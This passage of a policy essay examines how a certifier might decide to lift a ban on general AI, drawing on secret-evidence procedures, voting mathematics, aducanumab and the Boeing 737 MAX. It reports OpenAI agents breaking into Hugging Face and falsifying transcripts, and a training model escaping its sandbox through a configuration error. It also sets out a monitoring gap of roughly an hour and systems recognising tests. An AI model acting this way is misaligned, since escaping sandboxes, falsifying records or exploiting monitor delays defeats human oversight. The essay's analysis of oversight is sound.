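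The advocate can therefore point out weaknesses in an accusation but can't ask the accused whether it is true. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the arrangement could be fair only if the accused knew enough to give the advocate useful instructions. For example, a man can offer an alibi if he learns that he allegedly attended a training camp at a certain place and time, but not if he learns only that he is considered dangerous.

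In an AI case, the excluded party might be a scientist who challenged a developer's safety case. An advocate could read the full safety case but couldn't ask the scientist whether a surprising result was an error. The certifier could reduce this problem by clearing independent technical experts to help the advocate and by passing the advocate's written questions to the scientist after removing anything secret. It should also give the scientist a summary specific enough to answer.

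When even a summary would reveal too much, the certifier could refuse to rely on the evidence, but should do so only if the evidence favours lifting the ban. If a secret test showed that a system could escape its operators' control, it would be reckless to ignore the result because the developer couldn't see the details.

### Protected information in nuclear licensing

A company that wants the NRC to keep commercial information confidential must explain why in a sworn statement and normally supplies a version that the public can read. But the NRC keeps secret the detailed plans for protecting a plant from attack, whether or not the company wants it to, and gives access only to people who pass a background check and need the information.

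Opponents of a licence can ask to see protected documents while preparing their objections. But they must explain why they need documents they haven't read, often within days of the NRC's notice.

Even a group with a serious objection may not get a closed hearing. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California group, wanted to challenge the NRC's conclusion that a terrorist attack on a used-fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant would not significantly affect the environment. The NRC had withheld part of its analysis for security reasons and refused to hold a closed hearing where the group could contest the analysis. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011. An AI statute that gives challengers access to the evidence should also guarantee at least one of them a closed hearing.

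### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. Under rules called managed access, the inspected state can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing documents, logging off computers, and limiting the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. Under the convention's confidentiality annex, inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and a commission settles disputes about leaks.

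Managed access works best for narrow questions. A laboratory can report that a nerve agent is absent without revealing what a factory makes. An AI inspector might similarly confirm that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without copying the training data. Whether a system will obey its operators is a much broader question, and the answer might be in the material hidden from the inspector.

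Inspectors also can't easily tell a legitimate secret from a concealed violation. Their ability to do so is largely untested, because no state requested one of these inspections in the convention's first 25 years.

### What the MIRI draft keeps secret, and from whom

Under the MIRI draft treaty, a country would have to report any training run above 10²² operations before it starts and submit all the code and data with the report. The technical body's staff would examine this material under supervision, and a log would record their access. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site. At military and other sensitive sites, foreign inspectors might have less physical access and rely more on automated monitoring.

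The draft does much less to limit what the United States and China learn. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, without filtering. Scher and colleagues think each government will insist on reaching its own conclusions about compliance. However, this rule conflicts with other parts of the draft:

- The technical body can demand copies of a model during training. Article XIII says countries will not gain access to models they did not train, but under Article X the technical body would have to give an American company's model to China.
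- The technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also pass their reports to both governments. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would be safe only if the report contained nothing that could identify its source.
- An American intelligence agency that told the technical body about a hidden Chinese data centre would also be telling China. The agency might therefore keep quiet.

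Negotiators could require the technical body to share its findings with both governments while withholding model weights, whistleblowers' identities and the sources of intelligence.

Other countries might receive only a list of the tests and a summary of the results. The technical body may share details with them or the public if the Director-General considers this necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. That standard allows a warning in an emergency but doesn't require anyone to explain an ordinary decision. The Executive Council's veto could not undo a publication. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the tension between disclosure and confidentiality and note that the IAEA publishes regular reports despite its duty to protect secrets.

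Article VIII forbids countries from sharing banned research, including by publishing or teaching it. If a safety claim depended on such research, scientists outside the official bodies could not lawfully obtain what they needed to test it.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Another procedure is to let reviewers work on the owner's premises and publish only their results. OpenAI agreed to this after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two researchers from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research could see during six days at OpenAI.

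They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, and they had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems themselves.

The evidence was far from complete at first. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, which began with about 80 transcripts. By the second visit the researchers had about 285, but they traced a random sample of messages and found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back and supplied a much larger set, which METR estimated to cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message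 board. The researchers learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, which a certifier that had accepted the first selection would have missed.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of its own systems. OpenAI and METR agreed not to examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess the developer's proposed fixes. METR says such investigations could take weeks or months.

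METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 direct quotations, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said so. A certifier could include a similar statement, so that readers would know whether the hidden material matters without seeing it.

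Readers still have to trust METR, which admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement in drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The researchers also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

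METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, and OpenAI provided more data when the researchers found gaps. But a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that the law should compel access after serious incidents. Compulsory access is better for certification. The certifier should choose the questions, search the developer's records directly, use its own analysis tools and have the final say on redactions.

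### A minimum public record

Some evidence will have to remain secret even under good rules, but the certifier should still publish a short record of every finding. The table shows what such a record might contain for an imaginary application.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can operators shut down this version of the system within one minute, in the setting described? |
| Kinds of evidence | 400 shutdown tests at the developer's site, two outside reviews and one classified briefing |
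| Vote | 7 to 2 that the system meets the criterion |
| Dissents | Two members believe the system recognised the tests, so its behaviour in them proves little |
| Redactions | Training method: trade secret, reviewed again in two years. Flaw in an earlier shutdown mechanism: dangerous, no release date. |

For each redaction, the certifier should also say whether the hidden material affected the result and whether a cleared opponent saw it. Dissenting members should publish their own reasons, and the majority should be able to remove from them only what is secret or dangerous, not what is embarrassing. If the certifier can't publish this much, it should not make a positive finding.

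## Voting rules and the two kinds of error

A 7 to 2 vote cannot decide whether the ban may end until the law sets how many votes that finding needs. A higher quota makes false lifting (ending the ban when it should stay) less likely and false retention (keeping the ban when it should end) more likely. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate how much each likelihood changes.

### Nine independent members

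Suppose a panel has n members and makes a positive finding if at least k of them approve. Each member approves with probability a, independently of the others. The chance that exactly i members approve is

C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members from n. Adding up these terms from i = k to i = n gives the chance of a positive finding.

In a hypothetical vote, each of nine members has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe system (one that fails the exit criteria) and an 80% chance of approving a safe one.

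| Votes needed | Unsafe system approved (false lifting) | Safe system approved (correct lifting) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 98% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 91% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.002% | 44% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | 13% |

Requiring seven votes instead of a simple majority makes the panel about sixty times less likely to lift the ban wrongly, but raises the share of safe systems it rejects from 2% to 26%. Requiring unanimity raises that share to 87%, even though under the seven-vote rule the panel wrongly lifts the ban in only about one in 3,000 reviews of unsafe systems.

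A larger panel reduces both errors. With 25 such members and a simple majority, each error has a probability of about 0.04%. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if members vote independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compares this kind of result to an engineering theorem that enough unreliable components can make a completely reliable system. He points out that complete reliability takes infinitely many components, at infinite cost. The number of qualified people also limits the size of a certifying panel.

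### How many votes are enough

The right quota depends on how bad each error is. Let L be the loss from false lifting, B the benefit of correct lifting, and p the probability that the exit criteria are met. Lifting the ban gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L/(L + B)

If the loss from ending the ban when it is unsafe equals the benefit from ending it when it is safe, the ban should end once the probability that ending it is safe exceeds 50%. If the loss is nine times the benefit, that probability must exceed 90%. The authorising body should set the ratio of loss to benefit. Someone who considers the possible loss unlimited would never lift the ban without proof that doing so is safe.

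To turn votes into a value for p, the certifier also needs to know how likely the system was to qualify before anyone voted. In the example, a member is four times as likely to approve a safe system as an unsafe one, so each vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds of safety by four. Starting from even odds, a 5–4 vote in favour gives an 80% probability that the system is safe, and a 6–3 vote gives 98.5%. A legislature with a 90% threshold should therefore require six votes. But if only one applicant in ten was likely to qualify, a 6–3 vote gives only 88%, and the panel would need seven. A legislature that fixes a quota in a statute is therefore guessing how good the applications will be.

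### Errors that members share

These calculations fail if members make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of unsafe systems deceive the whole panel, perhaps because those systems recognise the tests every member relies on. False lifting is then 6.9% with a simple majority, 5.03% with seven votes and 5.00% with unanimity, which is the lowest any quota can achieve. Raising the quota from seven votes to nine would prevent almost no false lifting but would still cut correct lifting from 74% to 13%.

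A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of safety than a divided one. In this example, a safe system is only 2.7 times as likely as an unsafe one to win a 9–0 vote, because the blind spot would also lead every member to approve an unsafe system. A safe system is about 17,000 times as likely as an unsafe one to win an 8–1 vote, because a dissent rules out a blind spot that misleads everyone. Real blind spots don't always mislead every member, so the contrast would be smaller. *When Consensus Acquits* makes a similar argument about judges who may be under someone's control, and uses it to explain why the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

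Members who share no mistake in reasoning can still be wrong together if they all read the same safety case. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that a larger jury gets closer to the best possible interpretation of the evidence, but the evidence may mislead. If it misleads 5% of the time in each direction and the prior odds are even, no vote can justify more than 95% confidence, however large or united the panel. Members may still disagree about misleading evidence, so a higher quota reduces the chance of wrongly lifting the ban in this model. In the nine-member example, though, raising the quota above seven reduces the chance of correctly lifting it by nearly the same proportion.

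Shared error is easy to measure in AI models, which a certifier might use to read evidence, as METR did at OpenAI. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. He counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is roughly

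n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. In the main test r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could have exceeded 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and their unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. Experts who trained in the same field and read the same safety case may overlap more than those annotators did.

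Kohli tested models from 2024 and 2025, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight models, which together were worth 3.5 independent votes. Two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Using different models as judges therefore reduces the correlation between their errors, but not enough to make them independent.

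A certifier should therefore fund several different methods before it raises the quota. Some members could run behavioural tests while others examine the model's internal workings, with data the developer did not select. Members should also write down their own estimates before they talk to each other, as in structured elicitation. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a result that a single very influential source can limit a group's accuracy, however large the group is.

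### Two keys, or two doors

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure affects these errors. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at each level, with polyarchies, where any one of several decision makers can approve it. Engineers would call these series and parallel arrangements.

If two independent nine-member panels each vote by simple majority and both must approve, the chance of wrongly lifting the ban falls from 2.0% with one panel to 0.04%, while the chance of correctly lifting it falls only from 98% to 96%. If either panel's approval is enough, the chance of wrongly lifting the ban rises to 3.9%, and nearly every safe system is approved. A developer that can choose between two licensing agencies also needs only one approval, whatever quota each agency uses. When many states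 can each lift the ban alone, this problem becomes the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic state decides for everyone.

Extra approvals also take time and money. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost to find the best size and level of consensus for a committee. Even when approvals cost little, each one adds a chance of rejecting a safe system. If a safe system must pass ten independent panels, each with a 98% chance of approving it, it has only an 82% chance of passing them all.

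A rule that two separate bodies must approve is often called a two-key rule, after the two officers who must turn their keys together to launch a nuclear missile. It is most useful against blind spots that all members of a panel share. If each panel has a 5% chance of such a blind spot, and the two panels' blind spots are unrelated, requiring a simple majority on both would lift the ban 0.5% of the time when it should stay and 96% of the time when it should end. A single panel with the same chance of a blind spot, but required to be unanimous, would lift the ban 5% of the time when it should stay and only 13% of the time when it should end.

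This works only if the two panels have separate evidence. If both rely on the same tests, the 5% chance of error remains. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would each have a veto, but both would receive the same technical reports. A legislature that approves a finding because the certifier made it adds political consent but doesn't catch the certifier's mistakes.

### Why unanimity can backfire

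So far each member has voted according to their own evidence, but a unanimity rule may give them a reason not to. If a member has seen a worrying test result, her vote matters only if the other eight approve, because otherwise the application fails anyway. If eight people who voted honestly all approve, the system is almost certainly safe, so she should disregard her own result and approve too. But if every member reasons this way, the eight approvals become weak evidence that the system is safe.

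*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that requiring unanimity from a jury of such strategic voters can make both errors likely. The risk of convicting an innocent defendant can even grow with the size of the jury.

In their model, with even prior odds and a 90% threshold, a nine-member panel that must be unanimous approves 0.6% of unsafe systems and 36% of safe ones. Members whose own evidence is bad still vote to approve 46% of the time. If six votes are enough, the panel approves 0.3% of unsafe systems and 91% of safe ones, because with these numbers members do best by voting according to their own evidence.

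Real panels can talk before they vote, and a deadlocked jury can lead to a new trial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and finds conditions under which honest voting is rational and unanimity does better than any other rule.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put people in groups of three or six and gave each a private clue. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction when their clue pointed to innocence. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, found less strategic voting than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. Strategic voting is therefore a real danger, but probably a smaller one than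 the model implies. Members will also find it harder to vote against their own evidence if they must publish their estimates and reasons.

### Applying again and again

Allowing repeated applications raises the chance of lifting the ban wrongly. If each review has probability f of approving an unsafe system, the chance of at least one such approval in m independent reviews is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. If f is 2%, the chance over ten reviews is about 18%.

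A developer that applied every month would reach ten attempts in less than a year, while a two-year wait after each refusal would spread them over 18 years. Waiting doesn't make any single review more accurate, and a developer could still resubmit the same evidence in the hope of a different vote. The statute should therefore also require new evidence that bears on the reason for refusal.

The second panel should also count the earlier votes. Suppose the first panel votes 6 to 3 against a system, and the second votes 5 to 4 in favor on largely the same evidence. The combined vote is 10 to 8 against, so the certifier should not treat the later result as a reversal.

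A waiting period for each developer does not help if ten developers each apply once. The certifier could instead limit the total risk across reviews. To keep the chance of wrongly lifting the ban at least once to 2% over ten reviews of unsafe systems, each review must have an error rate of about 0.2%. A quota of six votes out of nine is slightly too lenient, so the panel would need seven. The higher quota rejects more safe systems, but this does less harm when applicants can return. A safe system has a 74% chance of passing a seven-vote panel at the first attempt, and a 93% chance of passing by the second if the reviews are independent.

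### Consensus, supermajorities and weighted votes

A consensus rule suits governments that would leave a treaty if outvoted, but on questions of fact it lets one mistaken or stubborn member block a correct finding.

A supermajority rule can still work with a few such members. The statute must specify whether abstentions count toward the total. If five of nine members approve, two object and two abstain, the proposal has 71% of the votes cast but only 56% of the panel. It would pass a two-thirds rule that counts only votes cast, a method similar to the whaling commission's, but fail one that counts the whole panel.

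Weighted voting gives more influence to members who are more often right. For independent members, the best weight is log(a/(1 − a)), where a is now the chance that the member is right. A member who is right 90% of the time should therefore outweigh five who are each right 60% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that suitable weights make a large independent group almost certain to be right. But the certifier would have to measure members' competence, which is as hard here as in Roger Cooke's weighted elicitation. Weighting also doesn't correct errors that members share. In Kohli's tests, accuracy weighting and another standard method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

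### An advisory vote: aducanumab

A quota limits false lifting only if the vote binds whoever makes the decision. In November 2020, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. One large trial had suggested a benefit, but another, almost identical, had not. The agency's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020) describes the committee's function as giving advice and recommendations.

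Committee members voted 1 yes, 8 no and 2 uncertain on whether the favourable trial, viewed alone, gave strong evidence that the drug worked (BioSpace, 2020). They voted 0 yes, 10 no and 1 uncertain on whether it could serve as the primary evidence given all the other results (Alzheimer Europe, *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*). Panel members also accused the agency of bias in how it had presented the analyses (BioCentury, *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate*, 2020).

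The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, using accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The marker was amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Dunn thanked the committee's members for their "candid discussion and feedback" in a memo to its chair that day (*Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, 2021). Three of the members resigned in protest.

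The committee had never voted on whether a change in amyloid was likely to predict a benefit. The closest question was whether the drug affected the biological signs of the disease, on which members voted 5 yes, 0 no and 6 uncertain. Everyone who took a position voted yes, but they were not a majority of the committee. An AI statute should specify in advance how to count "uncertain" votes, and if the authorising body changes the legal test after a vote, the panel should vote again on the new test.

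Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without completing the trial meant to confirm a benefit, so the FDA's decision remains hard to judge. The effect of overrides on a voting rule is easier to calculate. If an official overrode one negative finding in ten, whether or not the system was safe, the share of unsafe systems let through under the nine-member majority rule would rise from 2% to almost 12%. Even under a unanimity rule, it would be 10%.

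## When the developer signs off its own safety: the Boeing 737 MAX

The aducanumab committee at least put its doubts on record before the FDA overrode them. When a regulator lets the applicant's employees make the finding, no one outside the company may ever hear their doubts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every new American airliner before passengers can fly on it, has delegated much of its work this way for decades.

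### How delegation works

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the examination and testing required for a certificate to qualified private persons. Under the current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, the agency authorises a unit within a company to do this work. At Boeing, the unit's engineers are company employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply with the regulations. The FAA chooses what to delegate, does the rest itself and audits the unit.

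After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the plane's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing at first, and more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents for new software called MCAS, then delegated those too.

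The reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers. An engineer with a concern had to try to resolve it inside the unit before involving the FAA's experts. Boeing allowed some direct technical conversations with those experts, but the engineer had to give the unit a summary of each.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

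Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if the plane was both flying at a high angle to the oncoming air and pulling a high g-force. Flight tests then showed poor handling near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A faulty reading from one angle sensor could now trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

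Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move only a little over one degree in that time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind this assumption. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer. MCAS needed only about nine seconds to reach its full 2.5 degrees. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the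 FAA.

The numerical safety assessment had a weakness too. Boeing had to show that a "hazardous" MCAS failure would occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. It multiplied the chance of the failure by the chance that the plane would be in the relevant flight conditions, which it put at one in a thousand. The failure itself could then be as likely as one in 10,000 and still meet this limit. The reviewers said this wasn't standard practice, because the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests.

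### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew something about MCAS, but Boeing had scattered the description over many documents that went to different groups at the agency. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment when it extended the software to low speeds. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. References to MCAS were also removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that set training requirements didn't fully understand what pilots would face. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that board.

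The FAA had such poor information that it might have missed the danger even if it had delegated nothing. The reviewers nevertheless believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, and that a full description of MCAS would have prompted a separate technical review. Delegation and poor disclosure made each other worse, because engineers who are not responsible for a finding have less reason to ask for missing information.

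*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, a February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process itself was out of date. Because the MAX was a modified version of a plane certified in 1967, Boeing did not have to show again that unaffected parts were safe, and nobody had to analyse every interaction between old and new parts. A certifier that approves an updated AI model by examining only the changes could make the same mistake.

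### Two crashes before the grounding

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser but let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

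Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Until then, because the plane was already certified, the burden of proof had been on anyone who wanted it grounded. An AI statute could reverse that burden by automatically suspending an authorisation after a serious incident, until the certifier renews it.

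### Lifting the grounding

The grounding was in effect a ban on one aircraft, and this time the FAA did not let Boeing certify the fix. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found another fault, a flight computer failure that took them too long to overcome. Boeing then changed the software so that the plane's two flight computers check each other. A wider audit found wires to the stabiliser that ran too close together.

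A technical advisory board examined the result, with experts from NASA, the Air Force and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original certification. FAA pilots flew certification tests over three days in the summer of 2020. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe then tested the proposed training with airline pilots of varying experience. The FAA also published its proposed changes for public comment, and its administrator, Steve Dickson, flew the plane himself.

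On 18 November 2020, Dickson signed the order that ended the 20-month grounding. The new software compares readings from both angle sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can act only once each time the nose rises too far, and the pilots can always overpower it. The FAA also required airlines to separate the wires, test the sensors, fly each plane without passengers and train pilots in a simulator. FAA inspectors, not Boeing's, would approve each of the hundreds of planes built during the grounding.

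Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded in December 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced even this process, in FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA said the investigators' report contained unsubstantiated allegations. But how quickly pilots would react was one of the assumptions that had proved wrong the first time, and an applicant should have no contact with the pilots used to test such an assumption.

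### What other regulators added

Before the crashes, foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification. Afterwards, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) insisted on approving the changes itself. It reviewed parts of the design beyond MCAS and ran its own flight tests. It let the MAX return on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. EASA added a procedure for pilots to silence a false stall warning, which shakes the control column and had distracted both crews. It also temporarily barred pilots from using the autopilot on some precision approaches. Boeing agreed with EASA to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data, which Congress later required it to add across the fleet.

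China's regulator accepted Boeing's fix for the 737 MAX only in December 2021, and no Chinese airline carried passengers on the plane again until January 2023. The regulator had said it wanted the design changes approved, the pilots properly trained and the causes of the crashes established. Those are reasonable criteria, but China and the United States were also in a trade dispute, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was about safety.

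Boeing put the total cost of the grounding at around $20 billion, though it would have incurred most of that without any foreign review. EASA's ten weeks brought real improvements with little extra delay. China's longer review produced no comparable list of changes. Both reviews were effective because each authority could keep the plane out of its own airspace, whatever the FAA decided. A foreign AI regulator could similarly keep a system out of its market, but it couldn't stop another country from training one, and its refusal wouldn't keep out a system that had escaped.

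### The 2020 act and Boeing's powers since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change a plane's path without the pilot's direct input. The agency can't delegate findings on critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. It must approve the company employees who act on its behalf and assign them advisers from its own staff. Anyone who interferes with those employees' work for the FAA faces civil penalties. An outside panel also reviewed the safety culture of the company units that do the delegated work.

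The act kept delegation, and the FAA continued it on tighter terms. The agency had taken back routine final approval of each new MAX in 2019, and it did the same for Boeing's 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. A later audit by the Inspector General found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

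In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September it also let Boeing resume the final approval of some planes, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. This lets FAA inspectors compare their results with Boeing's on similar aircraft. It is a sensible way to return authority in stages, and an AI certifier could copy it for routine checks.

### The defence of delegation

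Most aviation authorities delegate certification work to manufacturers, because companies employ the people who know their aircraft best. The FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved. Its chair, Christopher Hart, cited a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger death on U.S. airlines in more than ten years.

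That record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not how much delegation contributed to that safety. Air travel also became safe over decades as investigators studied each crash and regulators rewrote the rules. A Boeing engineer with delegated authority usually checks a design against a standard that someone else wrote after an earlier failure. General autonomous AI has few such standards, so an employee of the developer would have to decide both what counts as safe and whether the company's system is safe.

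The staffing argument for delegation is stronger for AI than for aviation, since AI developers hire many of the people who could do a certifier's work. Some delegation may therefore be unavoidable. For instance, a developer's staff could confirm that the approved version of a model is the one running, because the certifier can easily repeat that check.

### Developers' own pauses in 2026

AI developers already make such decisions about themselves, with no regulator to delegate the power or take it back. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives as reasons the attack and early signs that the company's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also held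 back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", without stating how much would be enough. That run began again on 28 August.

OpenAI's second pause has also ended. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October. OpenAI said it resumed because it had tested its security, fixed the faults it found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

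Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company has restarted training but will train its most capable models without internet access until it believes its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents look for ways out of the training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected it to the outside. The company says they found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though this doesn't rule out a more difficult route.

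No outside body had to approve either restart. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, before the second pause, and that the company could redact what they published. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Anthropic will likewise decide for itself whether to start its postponed training run in January.

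OpenAI has since made its internal procedure more formal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run of this kind, and concedes that matching aviation's rigour will be difficult. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. An advisory group may look at the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both bodies are part of the organisation that wants to proceed.

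In the companies' favour, they stopped without a court order and before anyone had died, and OpenAI published many of the weaknesses it found. If every admission led to a 20-month shutdown, developers would have a strong reason to admit less. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring reports and basing the length of a suspension on the danger.

An outside examiner should still test the assumptions behind a restart, especially those about people. In August OpenAI described a monitoring system that is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the system first detected its activity. The certifier would need to find out how much damage the agent could do in that time, and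 use unannounced tests to check whether the staff on duty respond as planned.

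## Conflicts of interest and capture

Boeing's delegated engineers had an obvious conflict of interest, because the company that wanted the certificate paid their salaries. A certifier that kept developers' staff off its panels could still face conflicts of interest, because nearly everyone with the relevant expertise gains something from lifting or keeping the ban.

### Who gains from each outcome

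Developers of general AI gain most from lifting the ban, but their interests differ. A company with a system ready for approval would like to be the only one licensed. The company with the best model allowed under the ban may prefer a ban that preserves its lead. Firms that sell tool AI, such as software that reads X-rays, may also want to keep the ban, because a general system could do the same job and many others.

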